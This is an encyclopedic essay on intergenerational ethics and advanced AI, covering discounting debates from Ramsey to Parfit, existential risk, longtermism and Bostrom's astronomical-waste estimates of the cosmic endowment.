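# Obligations to Future Generations in the Development of Advanced AI

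## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Obligations to future generations are the duties that people alive now may owe to those who will live after them. They are relevant to the development of advanced artificial intelligence because companies and governments now face decisions whose effects could outlast everyone involved. They must decide how fast to build more capable systems, how much risk of disaster to accept, who will control the result, and what to do with the wealth it brings.

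None of these is settled. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two founders of the company that makes ChatGPT, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also propose limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want rival laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up. Such a limit bears on speed, risk and control.

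Control matters to later generations because it might last. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes the view that some coming technology, most likely AI, will let the people or machines that hold it keep their values in force indefinitely. This is usually called lock-in, an event after which one set of values or institutions shapes the future for a very long time.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had already put 5% of its stock into a charitable fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values that stake at about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the offering price. The pledges are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when to give or to whom, and the company has announced no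 timetable for the fund.

### Three arguments about the future

Three arguments support giving later generations a lot of weight in these decisions.

One argument for giving later is that invested capital grows. MacAskill calculates that at a return of 5% a year after inflation, a sum becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years, so a donor who waits can pass on far more than she could spend today. If that return is also one percentage point higher than the growth rate of the world economy, her fund's share of that economy becomes seven times as large over the same period.

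MacAskill uses the word "influentialness" for the expected good done by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time, instead of investing it. Another argument is that later people could be more influential in this sense, even with poorer opportunities, because they may know much more about science and morality.

The remaining argument concerns the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) write in *The case for strong longtermism* that the Milky Way alone has well over 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars, and that each could support trillions of lives before its sun dies. If those lives would be good, almost everything of value is still in the future, and people alive now could cause it to be lost.

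All three arguments assume that the future may be very long, but they can recommend different things, such as when to spend money. Investment growth and the greater influence of later people both favour waiting. MacAskill points out that if civilisation lasts for billions of years, a donor who waits a few centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future they could have influenced. A billion dollars invested at 5% becomes about $11.5 billion in fifty years, but if the main danger to humanity arrives within ten years, any growth after that comes too late to pay for protection against it. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to spend the fund. In that case, someone who cares most about the cosmic endowment would spend the smaller sum on protection now.

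Waiting to build the technology differs from waiting to spend money, because the cosmic endowment can itself be a reason to build later if the delay makes survival more likely. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades.

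A delay that does not improve safety is a loss, though. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, and because the universe is expanding, the number of galaxies within reach falls every year, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. So the cosmic endowment gives a reason for speed as well as a far stronger reason for safety.

### Expected value and existential risk

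Nobody knows the results of any of these options in advance, so people usually compare them by expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result.

In MacAskill's example, a donor thinks she has a 60% chance of using a grant well. If she does, it produces 1 unit of good, and otherwise it produces nothing, so the expected value of spending it herself is 0.6. She thinks a later person would have an 80% chance of using it well, so the expected value of passing it on is 0.8. She should therefore pass it on, and should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of good to do so. There is still a 20% chance that the later person will waste the money. These probabilities are the donor's own, based on what she knows today, even though the later person may live long after her and know things she does not.

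By the same arithmetic, a small reduction in the chance of an enormous loss, such as the loss of the cosmic endowment, can be worth more than a certain but modest gain. Greaves and MacAskill concede that any single action against human extinction is very unlikely to make a significant difference. Its expected value comes from the rare case in which it does.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives several examples of the second kind. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave survivors scraping a living, with advanced civilisation never returning. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep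 most future people in misery. People would still exist in each of these futures, but most of the good their existence could have contained would be lost, which is why Greaves looks for a definition broad enough to include them.

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the worry is about early extinction. Greaves does not treat the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe in itself. Our descendants might evolve into another species, or AI might replace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth. From an impartial point of view, neither would necessarily be a disaster, provided that the successors were intelligent, could feel, and lived well.

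The broad definition also includes some futures that sound pleasant. Greaves and Tarsney observe that even if people lived happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, never settling space can count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have achieved only a tiny fraction of what it could have. This is much broader than the everyday meaning of "catastrophe", so an estimate of the probability of existential risk may include much more than everybody dying.

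Someone living in the first year of a world dictatorship could not know whether it would last ten years or ten million. Greaves addresses this difficulty by distinguishing a permanent takeover from the risk of one. Even if only the distant future could show whether a takeover was permanent, people today can judge that a certain kind of takeover has a high chance of lasting, and work to make it less likely.

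### Whose wellbeing counts, and when

How bad would extinction be? Much depends on whether it is a loss when people who could have existed never do.

On the total view, one future is better than another if the total lifetime wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it is greater, so adding happy lives makes a future better. On a person-affecting view, the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, but whether extra people come to exist does not.

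Suppose two futures are exactly alike for everybody alive today. In one, humanity ends when the last of these people dies of old age. In the other, thousands of happy generations follow. On the total view, the second future is far better. A person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer it, since nobody in the first future is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Sudden extinction would be terrible on either view, but far worse on the total view. Bostrom, writing when the world had about six billion people, supposed that it would cut an average of 40 years from each life, for a total loss of 240 billion years of life. If no one alive can expect to share in the settlement of space, then on a person-affecting view this would be a huge disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. The total view also counts every good life that would have come afterwards.

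The choice between the two views also affects how fast to build. Bostrom argues that on the total view, safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with speed. People alive now are growing old, though, and advanced technology might arrive in time to extend some of their lives, perhaps enormously. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk that each year of delay deprives people of that chance against the risk that careless development kills them sooner.

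The phrase "will exist anyway" is too simple, because large decisions change who meets whom and which children are born. Almost everyone who lives in the distant future would not have existed if people today had chosen differently. Philosophers call this complication the non-identity problem.

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight just because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, relieving a headache 500 years from now counts about 1/145 as much as relieving the same headache today.

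The word "pure" excludes other reasons for preferring a benefit sooner: a promised benefit may never arrive, later people may be richer and so gain less from an extra dollar, and a dollar in hand can earn a return. A donor may prefer one dollar today to one dollar in 200 years because today's dollar could grow to $17,000 in the meantime. If she cares equally about the people living at both dates, she has no pure time preference. The social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a policy analysis reduces the weight of later costs and benefits. Economists have argued since 1928 over whether it should include any pure time preference.

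Even a low rate of pure time preference affects the three arguments unevenly. At 1% a year, a benefit 200 years away keeps about a seventh of its weight, which matters little for a fund that has grown 17,000-fold. At the same constant rate, a benefit 10,000 years away keeps less than one part in 10⁴³. Anyone who applies that rate without exception gives almost no weight to most of a future that runs to billions of years.

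### The best outcome and the required act

Expected value, the total view and pure time preference all help determine which outcome is best. Discussions of the far future often conflate this with the separate question of what people are obliged to do. Greaves and MacAskill call claims about value "axiological" and claims about what one ought to do "deontic".

Suppose a healthy woman learns that a stranger will die unless he receives a kidney, and that hers would be a match. If she gives it, he gains decades of life, while she loses some weeks to surgery and recovery and takes on a small risk to her health. Giving the kidney would very probably lead to the best outcome. Most people would admire her for doing so, but few would say she does wrong if she declines.

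Many moral theories explain such cases by a personal prerogative, which is a permission to give one's own life, family and plans more weight than an impartial observer would. Many also include side-constraints, which forbid certain acts, such as torture, even when they would do more good than harm. On such theories, the available act with the best outcome may be optional or even wrong.

The same gap appears in decisions about AI. The founder of an AI company might do the most good by placing all his shares in a fund for people in the twenty-third century. Even then, we would need a further argument to show that he wrongs anyone by keeping some of the shares or giving the money to a food bank this winter. Similarly, a government might make human survival slightly more likely by imprisoning AI researchers without trial, but that would not give it the right to do so.

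In their standard argument for reducing existential risk, Greaves and Tarsney make a claim only about value and leave open what anyone is required to do. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a claim about obligation, which requires the extra premise that very high stakes override comparatively minor prerogatives when no serious side-constraint stands in the way. They compare this to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives.

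## 1928–1992: how much to save for later people, and whether their gains count less

To decide what one generation should give up for the next, economists ask how much of its income a nation should save. What people do not consume can go into factories, schools and research, which let later people produce more. A dollar given up now can therefore bring later people much more than a dollar, which strengthens the case for saving. But the same growth also weakens the case, because later people become richer and gain less from each extra dollar. Heavy saving then means that relatively poor people give up income to benefit richer ones.

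### Ramsey's saving problem

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined a nation that lasts forever with a constant population and constant tastes, where no war destroys its capital and no later generation selfishly spends what earlier ones saved. He gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment because he thought that discounting it is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

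Plans for an endless future are hard to compare by total enjoyment, since almost any tolerable plan contains an infinite amount. Ramsey avoided this problem by supposing that enjoyment has a maximum rate, which he called Bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss over all time. That total can be finite if the nation approaches Bliss fast enough. Under the best plan, the amount saved each year, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, equals the gap between Bliss and current enjoyment.

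He illustrated the rule with invented figures for a family.

| Family income (£ a year) | Enjoyment (units a year) |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2 |
| 200 | 3 |
| 300 | 4 |
| 500 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

A family with £500 should save about £300 of it and live on £200. Spending £200 gives the family 3 units a year, which is 5 short of Bliss, and at that level an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. The rule holds because the £300 saved, multiplied by 1/60, equals the shortfall of 5.

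John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey an easy way to see why this is right. If the family saves £299 instead of £300, it reaches Bliss 1/300 of a year later. It spends that extra time at 3 units instead of 8, so it loses 5/300, or 1/60 of a unit, which is exactly what it gains by spending the extra pound. If the family instead lived on £300 and saved £200, its last pound of spending would bring only about 1/300 of a unit. Saving that pound would bring Bliss 1/200 of a year closer, which is worth six times as much, so the family should save more.

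Ramsey found that the right amount to save out of a given income does not depend on the interest rate, unless that rate is zero. He also admitted that a saving rate of 60% was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Some factors he had left out, such as population growth, would raise the figure further. Future inventions could raise or lower it, since they might create new needs worth saving for or make income easier to earn. He thought the most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy the savings.

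Ramsey disapproved of discounting later enjoyment, but he worked out what happens if people do it. At about three-quarters of a per cent a year, enjoyment today counts twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later, and four times as much as it would two centuries later. He argued that successive generations can share the same preferences only if the rate is constant. Suppose people in 1928 applied a high rate to the next fifty years and a low rate after that. They would compare 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, but people in 2000, discounting in the same way, would compare them at the high rate and want to change the plan made in 1928.

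Economists largely ignored Ramsey's paper for about thirty-five years, according to *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (Gaspard 2009). The Depression had left factories and workers idle, so the question of how much a fully employed nation should save for its descendants must have seemed remote.

### The Ramsey rule

When economists returned to the subject in the 1960s, they drew from the paper a condition that the best saving plan has to meet. They now call it the Ramsey rule:

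r = δ + ηg

- r is the yearly return on investment, after inflation.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference.
- η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, a 1% rise in a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth 1% less to her. If η is 2, it makes the dollar worth about 2% less.
- g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person.

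In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the economist Partha Dasgupta derives the rule by asking whether a small change could improve the plan. If the nation consumes one unit less this year and invests it, it can consume 1 + r more units next year. People will be richer by then, so each unit will be worth about ηg less to them, and the planner subtracts a further δ if she discounts for time itself. If r is greater than δ + ηg, the change does more good than harm, so the nation was saving too little. If r is smaller, it was saving too much. On the best plan, saving slightly more or slightly less brings no improvement, so r equals δ + ηg.

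If the planner has no pure time preference (δ = 0), later people count fully. With consumption growing by 2% a year, the social discount rate is then 0 + 1 × 2% = 2% when η = 1, and 4% when η = 2. These rates are positive only because later people will be richer.

Over a century, the choice of η makes a large difference. Growth of 2% a year makes people about seven times as rich after 100 years. A dollar given up today must then provide them with at least $7 to be worthwhile if η = 1, and about $52 if η = 2. An investment earning 3% a year turns $1 into $19 over that time, so it is worthwhile if η = 1 but not if η = 2, even though planners using either value care equally about everyone. Advanced AI could push the return on investment, r, and the growth rate, g, well outside this range.

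The rule can also favour later people. If they will be poorer, g is negative, and when δ is zero the discount rate is negative too. If consumption falls by 1% a year and η = 2, the rate is –2%, so an extra dollar does more good the later it arrives.

Dasgupta also calculates how much a nation should save, using a very simple model in which output is proportional to capital, including skills, knowledge and the natural world. Without pure time preference, the best saving rate is 1/η. That gives 50% for η = 2 and 67% for η = 1.5, the value the economist William Cline used in 1992 to study climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, which imply saving 98% of income if the return on capital is 5%. At the same return, William Nordhaus's 1994 values of η = 1 and δ = 3% imply saving 40%.

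Dasgupta calls the 98% saving rate outlandish, especially because the model gives the same rate however poor the nation is at the start. None of these three economists proposed such rates, and they worked with much more complicated models. But the exercise shows how much saving can be required when everyone gets equal weight, capital is productive and η is low. As η approaches 1 with δ at zero, the best rate approaches 100%, which would leave nothing to consume.

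### When it always pays to wait

The economist Tjalling Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), found a case in which impartiality gives no usable answer. If the population grows forever and each person's wellbeing counts equally, whenever she lives, there is no best plan, because any plan can be improved by saving more and enjoying the results later.

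Suppose a hundred people each give up one meal and invest it at 1% a year, the same rate at which their population grows. After 70 years there are 200 meals and 200 people, so everyone can have an extra meal, and twice as many people gain as went without. If they wait another 70 years, 400 people can each have one. Each postponement is an improvement, but if every generation postpones, the first hundred people gave up their meals and nobody ever eats the extra ones. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, traces the usual name for this, "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", to Koopmans.

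Koopmans could avoid the paradox without discounting if he counted wellbeing per head, giving each period the same weight however many people lived in it. The feast would then count for the same in 70 years as in 140, so waiting would gain nothing. But a person in a crowded century would count for less than one in a sparsely populated century. Someone who holds the total view cannot accept this, so the paradox remains for the people who care most about how many lives the future contains. Koopmans concluded that an endless future places "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

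A theorem that Peter Diamond published in the same year applies more widely because it doesn't assume population growth. Suppose we score every possible endless future numerically, so that tiny changes in people's wellbeing never make the score jump and a future scores higher if some generation gains and none loses. Any score that meets these two modest requirements has to give some generations more weight than others, as Dasgupta's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. We can avoid this by comparing running totals of wellbeing instead. One plan then beats another if, from some date onwards, its total so far is always at least as high. This treats generations equally but leaves some pairs of plans unranked.

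Both results depend on a future that never ends, which limits how much they should worry anyone who rejects pure time preference. If there is a last day, a best plan exists, though in Koopmans's model consumption still rises throughout and jumps near the end. Nobody knows when the last day will be. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already allowed that later happiness may count for less where it is less certain to occur, and a yearly chance of extinction enters the calculation just as δ does. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. A planner can discount for that risk without thinking that anyone who does live then matters less.

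Koopmans thought it unwise to commit to a principle such as equal weight before seeing what it recommends in a range of possible economies. The same caution applies to discounting. If production depends on a resource that runs out, a planner who discounts wellbeing may choose a plan on which consumption eventually falls to nothing, while one who does not discount can choose a plan on which it keeps rising.

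### Rawls's just savings principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected to setting the saving rate by adding up wellbeing across generations, because this might require poor generations to make heavy sacrifices for later ones that would be far better off. He also thought it arbitrary to use pure time preference to bring the rate down to a bearable level, since when a person lives is no reason to care less about her.

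His alternative was to ask what people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. They might be early and poor and have to save, or late and rich and enjoy the results. He could not apply his best-known principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, to saving across generations. The worst-off generation is usually the earliest, and nobody can send wealth back to it, so the principle would forbid the first generation to save anything, and everyone after it would stay poor.

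Rawls therefore proposed a separate just savings principle. People behind this veil of ignorance would choose how much each generation should save at each level of wealth, knowing that the same schedule applied to all of them. They would ask little of a poor society and more of a richer one. The saving is meant to build and maintain just institutions. Once these are secure, the duty to add to the total ends, though each generation must still hand on what it received. In Rawls's later version of the test, a generation should save as much as it would want all earlier generations to have saved.

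Rawls differs from Ramsey mainly in where saving stops. Ramsey's nation saves until being richer would bring it no more enjoyment, while Rawls's can stop at a much lower level of wealth, as long as its members can live as free and equal citizens. Rawls gave no figures, and it would be hard to derive any from his test. On his principle, a generation would wrong its successors by letting its institutions collapse, but it would not owe them vast wealth if it passed those institutions on intact. Philosophers also raise the broader complaint that morality asks too much when discussing matters other than saving.

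Shiell's answer to Koopmans reaches a similar bargain. Shiell rules out any plan in which consumption ever falls, so nobody can save for a burst of high consumption that leaves later people poorer. Early generations build up capital until it supports the highest consumption that can last indefinitely, and later generations agree to consume no more than that.

### Parfit's case against the social discount rate

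While economists debated the right plan for a hypothetical nation, governments were discounting real costs and benefits. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, notes that US federal agencies had to use a rate of 10% a year. At that rate, a benefit 50 years away counts for less than 1/100 of the same benefit today, and one a century away for less than 1/13,000.

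The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), thought it indefensible to count people's gains and losses for less because they come later. He and the economist Tyler Cowen extended the argument in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). They ask readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, a death 2,000 years later counts for less than a 400-millionth of a death now, so Cleopatra's dessert could easily outweigh it. Parfit also pointed out that nobody proposes to discount harm by distance, at a set rate per yard, although the people we owe most to usually live nearby.

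He accepted that we may often care less about remote effects. But he argued that there is always some other reason for this, that the reason matches the passage of time only roughly, and that we should count the reason itself.

Uncertainty is an example. Parfit considers a leak of radiation far in the future, which may do less harm because somebody will have found a remedy by then. At 5% a year, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The factor is actually about 300 million after 400 years and passes a billion after about 425, but this doesn't affect his argument. If we reasonably believe that a leak in 400 years is much less likely to kill anyone, we should multiply the deaths by that lower probability. Discounting at 5% instead means counting deaths that do happen as hundreds of millions of times less important, which hardly anyone believes they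 are. Predictions also don't become less reliable at a steady yearly rate, and some become more reliable with time.

He treats the wealth of later people (ηg in the Ramsey rule) the same way. It is a good reason for discounting where it applies, but g is an average. A policy may harm people who remain poor while everyone around them prospers, and a single rate for the whole economy would discount their losses as if they had prospered too.

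Some economists defended discounting by arguing that without it, a small benefit repeated for ever could justify any sacrifice today. Parfit replied that if we think there is a limit to what a generation must give up, we should apply that limit directly. Suppose the same sacrifice could prevent either a minor disaster soon or a major one later. A discount rate could favour preventing the minor one, but a limit on sacrifice could not, because the sacrifice is the same either way.

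Some also argued from democracy that if voters care less about the distant future, their government should too. Parfit distinguished whether a government may overrule its voters from whether the voters are right. A majority might want an aggressive war and not care about the foreigners it killed, but that would not make the killing acceptable. Robinson adds that David Hume and Jeremy Bentham, whose work underlies modern welfare economics, saw impatience as a fault for government to correct. Alfred Marshall compared impatient people to children who pick the plums out of their pudding to eat them at once.

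The hardest of these arguments to dismiss, I think most readers will find, is about family.

Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps more about their grandchildren than about remote descendants. Parfit partly agreed, but he doubted that we should care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth, so any discount for later generations should level off. He also denied that we may discount serious harms in this way. If fallout from a nuclear test will kill several people, he thought it would be no better for the US government to move the test to the Indian Ocean so that it kills foreigners instead of Americans.

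Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, defends some pure time preference on the ground that a generation may be partial to those closest to it. But generations overlap, which is awkward for any steady rate. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) works through a rate of 3% with 25 years between generations. The lifetime welfare of people over 50 then counts twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren. Many of these grandchildren are already alive, and few grandparents would regard such weights as partiality towards their family.

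### What else the money could do

The argument from opportunity cost does not depend on caring less about anyone. A project's opportunity cost is what the same resources would have produced in their best alternative use. Suppose a government can spend $1 million on a sea wall that will prevent $50 million of damage in 100 years. If it invested the money at 5% instead, it would have about $131 million by then. The people the wall would have protected could pay for all the damage and have $81 million left. Discounting at 5% leads to the same conclusion, since $50 million in a century is worth about $380,000 today, well below the cost of the wall.

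The economists' strongest reply to Parfit is that a project earning less than the market return helps later people less than investing the money for them would, so anyone who cares about those people should reject it. On this view, we use the discount rate to check whether we are helping them efficiently.

Parfit, and later Cowen and Parfit, answered that the test works only if the alternative investment is actually made. Somebody has to put the million aside, reinvest the returns for a century, and give the result to the people whose homes flood. If the government decides against the wall and people spend the money on holidays, those flooded lose $50 million of protection and get nothing in return.

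Parfit considers a policy that may cause genetic deformities in children. Suppose $1 million would adequately compensate each child. For a child born next year, the government must set aside nearly all of it now. For a child born in twenty years, it needs only about $150,000 if the money earns 10% a year. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, but it is no less bad for the child. An official who simply applied a discount rate might never notice that this lower cost is irrelevant if nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, because then nobody will pay compensation.

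Some benefits cannot earn a return. For example, a new airport might destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. People cannot invest the pleasure they would have taken in that countryside next year, so opportunity cost gives no reason to rank that pleasure above the same pleasure in fifty years.

The economists still have a good point where public spending displaces private investment. If the government borrows to build the wall, firms may build fewer factories, and later people lose what those factories would have produced. Parfit advised adding such losses to the project's costs and leaving the discount rate alone. Several economists had reached much the same position by a different route. Broughel (2021), in *Rehabilitating the Opportunity Cost of Capital in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, describes the method they developed between the 1960s and the 1980s to price displaced investment separately.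 If a dollar of capital yields 7 cents of consumption a year forever, and society discounts consumption at 3%, the dollar is worth 0.07 ÷ 0.03, or about $2.33 of consumption today. The analyst therefore counts each dollar of lost investment as a cost of $2.33 and discounts everything else at 3%.

Robinson found it odd that in 1990 opportunity cost still made prominent philosophers reluctant to challenge discounting, while economists were moving it out of the discount rate. The economists had instead begun basing the rate on the public's impatience, which was the argument the philosophers found unconvincing.

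The separate price of capital is hard to apply because nobody knows how much private investment a given policy displaces. Broughel finds that analysts who accept the method in principle usually ignore the adjustment in practice. The price also rises without limit as the discount rate approaches zero. A dollar invested then outweighs any amount of consumption, which brings back Koopmans's problem of consumption being postponed forever.

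Over a few decades, a government can often check whether the alternative investment exists, for instance by looking for a pension fund or a budget surplus. Over 400 years, the money would have to pass through about sixteen generations, any of which could spend it on itself. Ramsey had assumed this would not happen.

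## 2003–2021: what the accessible universe could hold, and what delay costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development* extends the idea of opportunity cost from public money to starlight. People with good enough technology could live on the starlight that now goes to waste, so each year that nobody captures it, the lives it could have supported don't happen.

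### Lives lost per second

Bostrom estimated the loss for only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković had suggested that a century's delay in settling it would mean at least 10⁴⁶ fewer lives (a 1 followed by 46 zeros). Bostrom thought this was a poor lower bound because it assumed that people could use all the energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to that. He based his own estimate on the number of stars instead.

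He assumes the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. A civilisation might get 10⁴² operations per second by surrounding a star with computers, based on designs engineers had already sketched. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. The computers around each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and those across the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so that is roughly 10²⁹ lives lost per second.

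He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a computer could run a human mind. If 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them at a time, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ lives never lived. That is about a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

The two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ because only the larger one counts simulated minds. For that figure to hold, such minds must be possible, have experiences, and matter as much as we do. Someone who thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that all three conditions hold still gets an expected loss of 10³⁵ simulated lives per century, a trillion times the biological figure. So even for a strong sceptic, simulated minds account for almost all the expected loss, unless she rules them out completely.

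### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom concludes that preventing extinction matters more than settling space sooner, because a delay loses only a small fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Speed would still be very valuable. By these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, which few charities could match.

Suppose the stars could support people at a steady rate for a billion years. Waiting 10 million years to settle them would lose 1% of the total. If humanity had a 99% chance of surviving to settle them, and the wait made survival certain, the gain would just offset the loss. Raising the chance from 50% to 51% would be a larger proportional improvement and would offset a wait of nearly 20 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, which is why Bostrom can say that one percentage point is worth "over"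 10 million years.

The number of lives per star doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. A reader who accepts only the biological figure should therefore accept the same trade. The number matters when we compare either loss with something else, such as curing a disease. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce. That conclusion depends on the future being enormous.

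We can use the 10-million-year figure to work out how much a delay must improve safety to be worthwhile, but not whether any particular delay would improve it that much. The figure is not a plan to wait that long. A species that stayed on Earth for 10 million years would also face natural dangers throughout the wait, and Newberry, whose estimates of future lives come up below, puts humanity's natural lifespan at about one million years.

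### What the argument assumes

Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least tolerable conditions. But it might choose not to. If a cruel government controlled the settlement, faster expansion would spread misery, and survival alone would not be a success. If that government could never be removed, its rule would itself be an existential catastrophe.

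He also assumes that value adds up, so a happy life is worth just as much however many other people are happy. He allows some exceptions. If we value diversity, for instance, a trillionth settlement may add little of it. But he argues that the conclusion still follows if a significant part of what we value keeps adding up.

Discounting is a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument than he suggests. He writes that his conclusion could accommodate "some degree" of it, which is true of the size of the waste. At 1% a year, lives a thousand years away count for about 1/21,000 as much as lives today, and dividing 10³⁸ by 21,000 still leaves a vast number. But discounting greatly changes how much delay a gain in safety can justify. At the same 1%, postponing the whole future by one year makes it worth 1% less, so one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about one year, not 10 million. To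 get anything like Bostrom's figure, a planner needs a rate of no more than about a billionth a year. Anyone with an ordinary rate of pure time preference therefore faces a conflict between speed and safety.

Finally, the space has to be unoccupied. Bostrom says in a note that he chose one supercluster partly because we can be less certain that nobody else will have reached a larger region first.

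### From "common endowment" to "cosmic endowment"

The 2003 paper uses the phrase "our great common endowment of negentropy" and never "cosmic endowment". Negentropy is, roughly, the order in the universe that can still do useful work. Bostrom was using "cosmic endowment" by 2014, when his book *Superintelligence* included a passage headed *How big is the cosmic endowment*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped make the term standard. In *Cosmic endowment*, Yudkowsky (2017) defined it as all the stars that probes from Earth could reach, which he put at about 4 × 10²⁰.

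The book estimates the total number of possible lives, whereas the paper had estimated the rate of loss. Suppose one star in ten has a habitable planet, and each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet, or 10³⁵ lives across about 10²⁰ stars. With digital minds, Bostrom's figure is at least 10⁵⁸. He adds that if each of these lives held a single teardrop of joy, we should "make sure these truly are tears of joy".

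Both totals assume that everything goes well. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates how many lives we should expect, given that much of that future may never happen. If humanity stays on Earth, with 11 billion people per century for a million years, there would be about 100 trillion lives. If it fills the Solar System and uses all the sunlight, there could be 20 quintillion people at a time for perhaps 2.5 billion years, or around 10²⁷ lives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that contributes 10²¹ expected lives. Newberry's average over these and larger possibilities is about 10³⁰ lives.

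So the case for a huge future doesn't depend on reaching other galaxies. But each estimate is measured in human lives, and Newberry assumes that this unit will still make sense. It may not if our successors can copy themselves, merge, or live for a million years.

### How to reach another galaxy

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could quickly start collecting this endowment.

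In their plan, automated machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors that orbit the sun. The first square kilometre of solar panels powers a little mining, and the mined material becomes more mirrors, which power more mining. Because each round of building speeds up the next, Mercury is gone after about 31 years. The mirrors then power giant electromagnetic guns, which fire probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. On arrival, the machine builds more probes and sends them to nearby stars.

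Stopping a probe is the hard part, because the guns that launch it stay behind and it has to carry its own fuel for braking. Better fuel lets the probe brake from a higher speed, so it can be launched faster.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Fuel for braking | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, using the mirrors' full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
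| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Much of this is optimistic. Nobody has built anything close to the 30-gram copier, and Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their fission rocket needs an efficiency they can't fully defend. If the copier weighed 500 tonnes, which they regard as an upper limit, the fusion launch would need about 11,400 years of the mirrors' output, which is still very short compared with a journey of billions of years.

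Under the plan, energy seems plentiful and speed valuable. Increasing the probes' speed from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies they can reach by about 36. In a blog post, *To reduce astronomical waste*, Armstrong concludes that a civilisation should take its time and then travel very fast. He argues that a million years of research would be worthwhile if it made the probes 0.1% faster, because a probe keeps its extra speed for the whole trip. Travelling 0.1% farther gives access to about 0.3% more volume, while waiting a million years loses only about 0.02% of the galaxies.

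### What slips away each year

That last percentage comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Light sent today towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never reach it, and the distance at which this becomes true is the edge of what we can ever affect. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this edge at 16.5 billion light years, after allowing for expansion, with about 20 billion galaxies inside. That is less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. Ord's total is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's because he uses a denser estimate of galaxies and takes the speed of light as the limit.

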